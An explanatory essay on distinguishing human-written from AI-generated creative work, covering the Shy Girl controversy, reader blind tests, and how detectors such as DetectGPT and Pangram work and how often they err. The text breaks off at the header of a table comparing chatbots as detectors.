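# Telling human-made from AI-generated creative work, and the limits of detection and attribution

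## What is being asked when someone asks who wrote a work

In March 2026 Hachette Book Group, one of the largest US publishers, cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, and stopped selling the British edition. Readers had argued online for months that a machine wrote the book, and a New York Times reporter had brought the publisher evidence supporting that claim. Ballard denied using AI herself, and in April Wall (2026), in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, still found no consensus on how the book was written.

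Disputes like this one arise because large language models (LLMs), programs that write text by repeatedly choosing the next word-piece, now produce stories, poems and essays that many readers rate as highly as skilled human work. The quality of a piece therefore no longer shows who made it. Such writing also seems to be common. *StoryScope*, a study of machine-made fiction by Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), reports that Pangram, a commercial program for detecting machine-written text, flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated.

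To find out where a text came from, people consult experienced readers, run detection software, compare plots, look for hidden marks that a model's operator added to its output, or ask the author for drafts and chat logs. Each method can answer only some questions about a work's origin, and "who wrote it?" combines at least four questions.

### Four questions in one

Someone who asks who wrote a work may be asking about its *prose provenance*, meaning whether a person or a model chose the words. They may be asking about its *idea provenance*, meaning who decided its content, including its events, its claims and their order. They may want to know the *human contribution*, or how much of the finished work comes from the person, which is a matter of degree. Or they may want to know the person's *unaided ability*, meaning how well that person performs without a model's help. Ability is a fact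 about the person, so the finished work is at best indirect evidence of it.

Suppose Rosa, a retired ferry pilot whose written English is poor, invents a story about a smuggler and a customs officer. She outlines eight scenes, including an ending she cares about, and a model turns the outline into 3,000 words. She replaces the last scene with 600 words of her own. Rosa wrote a fifth of the words but contributed far more of the plot, and all or nearly all of the ideas were hers. She could not have written the other seven scenes in English alone, though she might have told the story very well in Spanish. If a friend of hers took a model's outline and wrote every sentence himself, the words would be his and most of the ideas would be the model's.

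The label "AI-generated" can mean several things. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, a paper on the mathematics of detection, lists what people may mean by it: that some machine-produced words remain in the text, that most of the words came from a model, that a model wrote the first draft, that the main argument or the organisation began with the machine, or that the writer could not have produced the work without it. A text can meet some of these definitions and not others. Schnell's own paper is an example. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro connected the starting question to statistical decision theory, proposed early structures and drafted portions of the text. Schnell chose the problem and the direction of the argument, corrected the mathematics and rewrote most sections. Calling the paper simply "human-made" or "AI-generated" would misdescribe much of how it was written.

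*Shy Girl* became a scandal without anyone separating these questions. Ballard first published the novel herself in February 2025, and Hachette's British edition sold 1,800 print copies, according to Landymore's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI*. The early complaints were about style. Wall recounts that a self-described book editor on Reddit pointed to an adjective before almost every noun, similes for ordinary actions, and descriptions in threes. Max Spero, the founder of Pangram, then ran a test that suggested a model had generated 78% of the text. The Times ran its own analysis with several detection tools and found melodramatic adjectives, descriptions in threes, and gaps in logic, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. Apart from the gaps in logic, these are all evidence about who chose the words.

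Ballard told the Times that the writing was her own, but that a person she had engaged to edit the self-published version had used AI on it without her knowledge. If that is true, the 78% could be right and she could still have invented the story and written a complete first draft. The dispute is over who used AI and what the author knew, and a percentage of flagged text cannot settle either point. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, called accusations of AI use "incredibly difficult to prove" in Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), and asked how authors who had not used AI would show that their writing was human.

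Hachette has not said which question it thought it was answering. It described a thorough and lengthy review of the text and, as Somers reported in *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated* (2026), maintained that its imprint Orbit decided to cancel the book before the Times article appeared. It has made no definitive statement on the allegations. *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, by the Authors Guild, the main American writers' organisation, left open what the review consisted of and whether Ballard had a chance to respond to it.

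### Planning a text and putting it into words

Linda Flower and John Hayes distinguished having ideas from finding words for them in *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981), which remains a common starting point for research on writing tools. They divided writing into planning, translating and reviewing. Planning covers generating ideas, organising them and setting goals, and reviewing covers evaluating and revising, according to *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026). Translating means turning thought into words, as Writing Commons' *Problem-Solving Strategies for Writers* puts it.

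Idea provenance then roughly concerns who did the planning, and prose provenance who did the translating. Reviewing can affect both, since cutting a scene changes a story's content, while swapping one verb for another mostly changes its prose.

The fit is only rough, because Flower and Hayes did not describe a sequence of stages. Rereading them in *the process of writing*, Thomson (2026) stresses that any of the three processes can occur inside any other, so a writer may plan in the middle of a sentence. This matters for mixed work, because no outline is complete and whoever turns it into prose also does some of the planning. Rosa's outline had the customs officer search the boat in scene four, but left open what he notices first, whether he lies to his superior, and how long he hesitates. The model settled those points as it wrote, and some of them are plot. "Her ideas, its words" is therefore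 true of the broad plan but less true of the details.

A person's share of a work can also shrink after they contribute, if AI then processes the text. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) treats collaborative writing as a sequence of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and examines what happens when a human takes on different stages. According to the paper, researchers still know little about how much of the human's contribution survives later AI processing.

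Earlier research reported in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) found that writers accept different kinds of AI help depending on what matters most in the work. When content is the main contribution, they tend to resist AI during planning and accept it for the wording. When a personal voice matters most, they will plan with a model but do not want it to write or revise the text.

### Who asks which question

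Judges of a literary prize ask whether the entrant had the ideas and chose the words, while a publisher asks mainly who chose the words. A school asks what the student can do unaided. The US Copyright Office asks whether a person contributed enough to count as an author, which it decides "on a case-by-case basis", a phrase Friedman quotes in *AI and Publishing*.

Hachette's own rules are stricter about words than about ideas. Hachette Book Group's *Author AI FAQ* (2025) lists brainstorming "book or character ideas" with an AI tool among the uses that authors need not disclose. The text has to be the author's own, and authors must give their editor a summary of any AI use in creating it. Part of the reason is commercial, since a publisher cannot protect machine-generated text by copyright. Bloomsbury's *AI Policy for Authors and Illustrators* (2025) similarly lets authors brainstorm with AI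 but not submit text that it generated. It seems that an author who took a premise from a chatbot but wrote every sentence would comply with both policies, while Rosa would not.

The limits of that tolerance are unclear. The Authors Guild advises that outlining with AI is generally permissible, but warns that an entirely AI-generated plotline, or characters taken wholesale from a model, may break the author's contractual promise that the work is original. Hachette UK, in *Our Position on AI*, opposes "machine creativity", a phrase broad enough to cover plots as well as prose. Neither says where, between a brainstormed idea and a borrowed plot, using AI becomes unacceptable. Russell and colleagues expect the issue to grow because they think originality is coming to depend more on how a work is conceived than on how it is written.

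Besides a student's ability, schools want to know whether the student followed the rules. As Schnell points out, a student can clearly be the author of an essay and still have broken the rules on outside help. A classmate who ran a permitted grammar checker over her essay is still its author.

### How a model writes and what a detector reports

Most detection software addresses only prose provenance, and understanding its results requires some idea of how a model produces text. A model works in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, usually by a random draw that favours more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A whole story takes thousands of these steps.

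The same probabilities can be used to examine an existing text. Suppose that after "She opened the", a model gives "door" a probability of 1/2 as the next token, and then gives a full stop 1/4. The probability of the pair is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. So "door" has a surprisal of 1 bit, the full stop 2 bits, and the pair 3 bits. If the writer had instead put "wound", which the model gave a probability of 1/64, followed by a full stop at 1/4 again, the surprisals would be 6 and 2 bits, for a total of 8.

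Surprisals are convenient for long texts because they can be added, whereas probabilities have to be multiplied. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of tokens gives an average, here 1.5 bits per token for the door and 4 for the wound. Many papers instead report *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to that average, or about 2.8 for the door and 16 for the wound.

A model draws its tokens from its own probabilities, so its prose tends to have low surprisal when the same model or a similar one measures it. Low surprisal is only a hint of machine origin. Schnell notes that people writing in a second language, or in a technical field with standard formulations, also produce predictable prose. The measurement depends on the model too, since another model might have given "wound" a fairly high probability.

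A *detector* is software that takes a finished text and estimates whether a model wrote it. Some detectors work from surprisal, and others learn from large collections of labelled examples. Both kinds usually output a score, and someone has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which the detector flags a text. At a given threshold, the *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, and the *detection rate* is the share of machine-written texts that it flags.

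In a hypothetical set of ten texts scored out of 100, the five human ones score 5, 10, 20, 35 and 60, and the five machine ones score 30, 55, 70, 85 and 95.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% (2 of 5) | 100% (5 of 5) |
| 50 | 20% (1 of 5) | 80% (4 of 5) |
| 65 | 0% (0 of 5) | 60% (3 of 5) |

A higher detection threshold flags fewer human writers by mistake but misses more machine text. A detection rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the false positive rate at the same threshold.

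To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies across its full range. The area under it is the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. In the example, the machine text scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of a machine text and a human text, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. A detector that guessed would get 0.5, and one that ranked every machine text above every human text would get 1.

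A detector can have a high AUROC and still wrongly flag human writing, the failure that matters most to an accused writer. If the five human texts had scored 5, 10, 20, 25 and 99, the AUROC would still be 0.8. But a human text would have the highest score, so any threshold that caught a machine text would also flag that human text.

All three measures also depend on someone having already sorted the test texts into human and machine. With Rosa's story, the difficulty is deciding which label applies. A flag on it counts as a success if the testers label the story "machine" and as a false positive if they label it "human". Schnell argues that a detector can therefore have excellent figures even when the rule behind its labels has little to do with what the person using it wants to know.

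## How well readers tell human from machine writing

Readers suspected AI writing in *Shy Girl* before detection software was used on it. That is the usual order, since anyone who opens a book can form a suspicion about it. Researchers have tested how far such suspicions can be trusted, using stories, poems, news articles and reviews.

### Why fluent prose used to be evidence

Readers and editors could once reasonably take smooth, well-organised prose as a sign of the writer's ability and effort. Writing it took years of practice, and then hours of work for every few pages, so a careless or unskilled writer could not easily fake it.

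Language models produce these qualities because of how they are trained. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in large amounts of human writing, which rewards grammatical and coherent continuations. They then usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers, which rewards prose most people find agreeable. The psychologist Cameron Jones, quoted in Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), compares the result to an "average, inoffensive and accommodating individual" who can appeal to almost anyone.

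Fluency still shows that a text came from a competent source, but that source may be a program anyone can use, so fluency no longer shows that the text took much effort to produce. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, estimated that the trained writers they hired would charge about $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript. A model following a prompt generates that much raw text for about $3.

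### Blind tests with stories and poems

One of the larger tests, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, appeared in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. In their first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories. People wrote three of the stories and ChatGPT wrote the other three, on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The researchers told each participant that the author was a person or an AI system, sometimes falsely. Il Foglio reports that readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and that believing a person was the author raised ratings by about 3%. *Bot or not*, an earlier version of the paper with 1,498 participants in this experiment, shows the same pattern.

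In two further experiments, 905 participants each read a pair of stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and had to pick the one written by a person. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, where guessing would give 50%.

If the participants divided evenly, about 450 people took each test, and guessing would have given them a score between about 45% and 55% nineteen times out of twenty. The lower score, 40%, therefore suggests that readers noticed a difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

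Six stories are a very small sample, though, and recruiting more readers does not make it larger. ChatGPT may have happened to produce three good stories, or the human writers three weak ones. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used a broader sample, in which 100 students each wrote a story from a different prompt and ChatGPT wrote from the same 100 prompts. Their 380 readers enjoyed both kinds equally but found the students' stories more absorbing. The evidence that general readers cannot recognise machine fiction is stronger than the evidence that they prefer it.

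Michael Farrell, a researcher at IULM University in Milan, gave 69 professional translators three complete stories in Italian, one by a human author and two by ChatGPT-4o, and asked how likely each was to be machine-made. *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (2026) reports that nearly as many translators got the classification backwards as got it right. Farrell then gave the same stories to volunteers at a public library without mentioning AI. The human story, Alberto Moravia's *L'incosciente* (1954), averaged 6.83 out of 10, and the two machine stories 7.33 and 7.42 (*Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, 2026). The gap could easily be due to chance, because there were only 18 usable sets of scores and individual scores typically varied by about two points. Readers who tried to name an author linked the machine stories to Cesare Pavese and Italo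 Calvino, and Moravia's to a writer who was apparently the English novelist Nick Hornby. ChatGPT's prompts imitated Moravia's plot as well as his style, so the comparison was mainly a test of prose.

In an earlier study of poetry, Porter and Machery (2024) found that readers correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or a machine only 46.6% of the time and rated the machine-written poems higher for rhythm and beauty, as Dibia (2026) recounts in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*.

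### Imitations of fifty authors

Chakrabarty and colleagues set a harder task, imitating celebrated authors well enough to satisfy people with literary training. They chose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and hired 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing. The writers earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in one author's style. For each passage, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a detailed account of the intended content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

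Readers then saw unlabelled pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by a machine. In one task they chose the better-written passage. In another they also saw a passage by the real author and chose the closer match in style. The 28 MFA writers were the expert readers and never judged their own work, while 516 college-educated people recruited online represented the general public. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

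The results are reported as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If readers choose the machine's passage three times in four, the odds of choosing it are 3, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 1/3. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 9. A ratio of 1 means no preference, a higher one favours the machine, and a lower one favours the human. Because these odds are reciprocals, the ratio is the square of the machine's odds, which makes a preference look stronger than it is. In the table below, the shares for the fine-tuned models come from the study, and those for the prompted models are calculated using the same arithmetic.

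| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: share choosing the machine | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, style | 0.16 | about 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA readers, quality | 0.13 | about 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | about 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | about 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

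With prompting alone, the trained readers clearly preferred the human passages, while the general readers leaned towards the machine passages on quality. *Fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on chosen texts, reversed the trained readers' preference. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors from their list and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn such descriptions back into the author's own words. They kept the test's target passages out of the training data. With the fine-tuned models, the trained readers also preferred the machine passages, narrowly on quality and by a wide margin on style.

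The fine-tuned model won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, and its lead was statistically significant for 21. Training on more of an author's books made no visible difference. The median cost per author was $81 for training and 100,000 words of raw text, excluding the human work needed to turn that text into a publishable book.

Several features of the design limit what the experiment can show. Readers chose the better passage rather than guessing which one a machine had written. General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. Even in the fine-tuned comparison, their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so their 70% is an average over very different tastes. The human writers were working to order in somebody else's voice. Because the passages were 450 words long and their content was specified in advance,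 the experiment tests prose and cannot show whether a model can invent and sustain a plot.

The researchers also ran the passages through Pangram, a detection program, which flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Prompted chatbots have writing habits that both software and trained readers can detect. Vauhini Vara, a novelist quoted in the paper, calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Fine-tuning a model on a single author's work replaces that voice with a different one.

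To test whether such habits explained the trained readers' dislike, the researchers ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of the relationship between two variables is explained by a third. Among the prompted passages, MFA readers were less likely to choose those with higher Pangram scores, and the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of that relationship. Among the passages from fine-tuned models, it accounted for 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

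The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reverses the preference by removing the machine's stylistic quirks. The direction is plausible, but three measured features of style, including clichés, explained only about a quarter of the link for the prompted passages, so most of what put the trained readers off remains unidentified.

Larger, less controlled tests have had similar results. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI-generated passages, and a New Yorker report that accomplished novelists struggled to tell imitations by fine-tuned models from human writing.

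### Why readers take easy prose for a person's

The most likely explanation for a score below 50% is that many readers treat their own enjoyment as evidence that a person wrote the story. They expect machine writing to be worse, so when one story in a pair reads more easily or moves them more, they attribute it to the person. That rule was sensible when machines wrote badly, but it fails when the machine's story is easier to read.

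Weisberg similarly argues in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) that people underestimate what AI can do because they assume creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience. The same assumption can make readers doubt that a person wrote a difficult text. One participant in the poetry study, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, decided that a T. S. Eliot poem was not written by a person, saying it made no sense and could not have come from someone with feelings.

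Farrell's three stories fit the pattern. The library readers' favorite, a ChatGPT story, was also the one that his translators and an earlier group of translation students had judged most likely to be written by a human. The library readers' least favorite was Moravia's story, which the students had judged most likely to be machine-written. Farrell warns that three texts are too few to establish a correlation.

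Readers also use more specific cues, many of them wrong. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman studied short self-descriptions of the kind people write for online profiles. Readers took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author. According to Stanford HAI, correct grammar also misled them. Models can easily produce all of these features. Because the cues are predictable, the researchers could use them to select machine text that readers judged "more human than human", meaning it passed for human more often than real human writing did.

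Outside the laboratory, the same rule leads readers to accuse authors of using AI. Dibia examined 863 reviews with one to three stars, covering 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight non-fiction categories. Using a language model to score the reviews, with a human check on a sample, he found 38 (4.4%) in which the reviewer suspected AI authorship. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI, where all the suspicions concerned just three titles, and below 6% in every other category.

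Of the 36 accusations whose grounds could be classified, eight cited the writing style, seven cited shallow or generic content, and seven gave no evidence. One reviewer who cited style pointed to the em dashes and three-part sentences in *The Coming Wave*, much as critics of *Shy Girl* complained of descriptions in threes. Only seven accusations relied mainly on evidence about how the book was produced, such as visible AI images or an author who did not seem to exist.

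Two of the accusations are certainly wrong about where the text came from, because the books were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Dibia reads such complaints as a new way of calling a book formulaic. He looked for suspicion only in unfavourable reviews, so his figures cannot show how often satisfied readers suspect a machine. They do fit the laboratory results, in which people attribute writing they enjoy to a person and writing they dislike to a machine.

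Bland style is a poor basis for accusing a particular author of using AI, because readers will suspect formulaic human writers and miss well-tuned models. Prompted chatbots write blandly, so a bland style may still raise the odds somewhat that a text is machine-written, but a great many people write that way too.

### Who can tell

Averages near 50% could hide a minority of readers who are very good at the task, but a short quiz is not enough to identify them. In 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight very short fantasy stories on his blog and asked visitors which were AI-generated. The 964 people who voted were collectively right about three of the eight, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Lawrence (2025) points out that someone guessing at random would get at least six right about 15% of the time. One of the professional authors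 who had contributed a story also took the test and got four of five guesses wrong.

Literary experience does not seem to help much. Sears and Weisberg found no link between self-reported expertise in fiction and success at picking the human story, but people who reported expertise with AI scored better. Professional translators in Farrell's test had inconclusive results on average, and nearly as many got the stories exactly the wrong way round as got them right. With news articles, however, knowledge of the subject may help. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on articles by humans and by six language models. Participants could not reliably tell the two apart, but those who reported expertise in the subject did better. Perhaps knowledgeable readers can spot factual mistakes in news articles, which they can seldom do in invented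 stories.

The best human detectors identified so far are people who use language models for their own writing every day. In work that preceded their *StoryScope* study, Russell and colleagues (2025) found that such people recognise AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and can point to the cues in the text that they relied on, according to Dibia's summary. Presumably they read so many chatbot drafts that they learn which words a chatbot tends to use and how it tends to end paragraphs. Ordinary training has helped people much less. In tests with GPT-3, an earlier model, it raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

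How far this skill extends to fiction is uncertain. Sears and Weisberg found a link between AI expertise and accuracy, which suggests that it may extend, but participants described their own expertise, and as a group they scored no better than chance. One of Farrell's library readers, a university teacher of French who regularly checked students' work for AI use, identified both machine stories although nobody had told her that any were present. She is only one reader, and she may have known about Farrell's research.

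The skill is also likely to fail on fine-tuned prose. Habitual users learn the voice of the standard chatbots, and fine-tuning on an author's books removes much of that voice. MFA readers strongly rejected the prompted imitations but came to prefer the fine-tuned ones. They were not asked to identify the machine-written text, so the experiment did not directly test recognition. A reasonable guess is that a daily user would do well on a story straight from a chatbot and much worse on one from a model trained to write like a particular novelist.

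Mixed work is also hard to judge, because readers may notice a real difference between texts that doesn't show whether a human wrote them. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that detection software would scan the result. He then showed 251 judges pairs of pieces, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. But most of the text in both groups came almost word for word from the chatbot, so strictly speaking, neither piece in a typical pair was human prose. The result may also be a fluke, because the nearly 2,000 judgements cover only 41 documents, and a few unusually likeable ones could produce it.

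### What readers do once they know

Readers rate machine writing lower when told what it is, even if they cannot recognise it themselves. In 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans showed people the same ChatGPT writing and varied only what they said about its origin. Disclosing that it was AI-generated lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

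PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes researchers' repeated attempts to remove the penalty readers apply to AI writing. The first five experiments varied the writing itself, comparing poems with stories, first person with third, and human characters with animals, aliens and robots. Others made the AI seem more human or presented the work as a collaboration between a person and a machine. Nothing reliably reduced the penalty, and participants regarded the AI work as less authentic and enjoyed it less.

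The penalty is modest, and it may affect opinions more than behaviour. Abel and Johnson gave people an AI-generated story and told only some of them that AI had written it. Those who were told judged the story more predictable and less authentic, but they were willing to give up as much money and working time as the others to finish it. Berg and colleagues ended their experiments in mid-2024 and leave open whether the penalty will last as AI writing becomes commonplace.

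*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that human judges of literary style favoured work labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, and that AI models acting as judges favoured it by a larger margin. Readers and automated screening systems could therefore both mark down a writer who discloses AI use.

Readers therefore judge authors more harshly for disclosing AI use, while authors who conceal it often face no penalty. Rosa, who planned her smuggling story and wrote its last scene, would gain little by explaining that the model had only put her outline into words, because describing the work as a collaboration did not reliably soften readers' judgements. If she said nothing, most readers would be unable to tell that she had used a model. Many authors seem to have decided not to disclose. In a separate study summarised by Dibia, Chakrabarty and colleagues ran detection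 software over 14,419 self-published genre novels on Amazon. Books with substantial AI-generated text were selling in commercial numbers, and none of them disclosed it.

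## How software detects machine-written prose

Readers in blind tests score close to chance, but the best detection software now classifies the same kinds of text almost without error. The earliest programs measured how predictable a text was to a language model, while most commercial detectors now learn from large collections of labelled examples. Since 2026, general-purpose chatbots have been about as accurate as the specialised products when simply asked who wrote a text.

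### Testing how predictable a text is

Machine prose tends to have low surprisal, meaning that its words are easy for a language model to predict, so the simplest test flags text with low surprisal. According to *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), the original version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, combined perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much the perplexity varies over the text. But some human writing, such as a lease, is just as predictable as machine prose.

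DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by comparing a text with slightly altered copies of itself. A small model rewords a few phrases at a time to produce many variants of the text. A larger language model then calculates the probability of the original and of each variant. If *x* is the text, *x̃* a variant and *p* the probability under the larger model, the score is

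*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average of log *p*(*x̃*)

*d* is the average surprisal of the variants minus the surprisal of the original. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so most changes to its wording make the text less likely and *d* is high. A person does not choose words by the model's probabilities, so changing their wording makes the text more likely in some places and less likely in others, and *d* stays closer to zero.

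Suppose a clause in a solicitor's lease has a surprisal of 40 bits, and four variants of it have 39, 42, 41 and 42. The variants average 41 bits, so the difference *d* is 1. A paragraph from a chatbot's story has a surprisal of 60 bits, and its variants have 66, 69, 64 and 69, which average 67, so *d* is 7. The lease looks more like machine text if we use surprisal alone, but the story does if we use *d*. A real test needs more variants, and Emi and Spero used 100 for each text.

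*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) describes Binoculars, a free program from 2024 that uses two language models. It divides the text's surprisal under one model by the average surprisal that model assigns to the other model's predictions at the same points. An odd subject raises both numbers, so a machine-written story about something strange still gets a low ratio.

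These tests need no training examples, but they have mostly fallen out of use for serious work. They are most accurate when run with the model that wrote the text, but the companies behind the leading chatbots keep their models private. They also mislabel famous human texts as machine-written. The Declaration of Independence, for example, appears so often in training data that models can predict every word. In the StoryScope tests by Russell and colleagues, Binoculars scored only 55.9 out of 100 on long fiction, measured by macro-F1, which gives human and machine texts equal weight.

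### Classifiers trained on matched pairs

Developers train a classifier by showing a neural network many texts labelled "human" or "machine" and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. They don't tell the network which features to look for, and the hard part is choosing examples that teach it the right ones.

Pangram began with about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that few could contain machine text. Emi and Spero then had language models write a "synthetic mirror" for each human text they used, on the same topic and at about the same length. For a restaurant review, they asked for a review of the same business with the same star rating. For a student essay, they had the model suggest a title and then write a new essay under that title. Without this matching, a network trained mostly on machine essays and human product reviews would have learned to tell essays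 from reviews. They also removed phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay", which the network could have used to identify machine text without learning anything about prose.

Adding more pairs at random soon stopped helping. Accuracy stayed at about 98% even with a million examples, apparently because nearly all of them were too easy to teach the network anything more. Emi and Spero therefore used the classifier to find harder examples. They trained a first version on 360,000 examples and ran it over the large pool of human documents, where any document it flagged was a mistake. They took up to 10,000 of these mistakes from each genre, had models write a mirror for each, added both to the training set and trained again, repeating the process until the classifier stopped improving. Without the mirrors, the network could learn that anything resembling the difficult human texts must be human.

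The false positive rate on human documents kept out of training fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. It fell from 0.85% to 0.01% for books and from 1.51% to 0.02% for creative writing. The classifier did worse on unfamiliar genres. When Emi and Spero excluded all email from training, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company.

A simple choice between "human" and "machine" does not suit a text that a person wrote and a chatbot then polished. In 2025 Pangram published EditLens, a method for estimating how much AI has edited a text. Its developers measure how far AI-edited texts have moved from their human originals, then train a model to predict that distance from the edited version alone. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has used the technique in its products since version 3.0. In version 3.3, a score of up to 0.25 means human,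 0.25 to 0.5 lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 moderately assisted, and anything higher AI. A score of 0.6 is therefore an estimate of how heavily AI reworked the text, not a 60% chance that a machine wrote it.

### How often the classifiers are wrong

Pangram's published error rates for its own detector are very low. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai et al., 2026) reports that the program wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts, or about one in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of machine texts. The false positive rate varies by genre. According to *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero et al., 2026), that earlier version wrongly flagged 0.01% of long-form creative writing but 0.49% of poetry, or about one poem in 200.

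All of these authors work for the company or with it. Jenna Russell, who led the StoryScope study, also co-wrote the Pangram 4 report.

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. The researchers, who declare no conflicts of interest, then ran three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an older free classifier trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The table shows the results when passages scoring above 0.5 are flagged as machine-written.

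| Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed (range over four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.11% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa misses little only because it flags almost everything as AI-written. Pangram made no errors in 1,992 attempts on human texts, but its true error rate on them could still be as high as about 0.15%. The human novels were also an easy test because they came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly out-of-copyright books, and prose that old differs from a chatbot's in ways that a new novel's might not.

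Epoch AI, a research group, ran a harder test in June 2026 with 495 passages by 99 well-known bloggers, scientists and fiction writers, all published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19, including 16 fiction passages, or about one in ten of the fiction. In a larger sample, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period in which the researchers expected almost no machine text. A free detector flagged 1,593 of the same pages.

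Good detectors can still disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an earlier version of Pangram on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as machine-written. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those Pangram detected AI and GPTZero did not.

### Asking a general model

In May 2026 a story that went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize drew accusations of AI use. Many people mocked Granta, the literary magazine that had published it, for asking the chatbot Claude whether AI had written it. The charge of misconduct did not stand. Researchers had also long regarded chatbots as poor detectors of AI writing, which was accurate in 2024.

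Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, one document at a time with the same instructions and no web access. Each model had to list its evidence with quotations, then estimate from 0 to 1 how much of the prose and how much of the ideas came from AI. An estimate of 0.5 or more counted as "AI".

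The documents came from 24 public datasets of fiction, essays, news, peer reviews and other writing, and covered all four combinations of human or AI ideas with human or AI prose. Ten of the 72 models judged all 36,427 documents, and all 72 judged a sample of 860. In 229 of the sampled documents, a person supplied both the ideas and the prose, and in 287 a model supplied both. In another 294, a model wrote up or reworked what a person wanted to say. The remaining 50 were stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas.

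The first table gives the percentage of the sample that each system attributed to the correct author. The average weights each combination equally.

| System | Human prose, human ideas | Human prose, AI ideas | AI prose, AI ideas | AI prose, human ideas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
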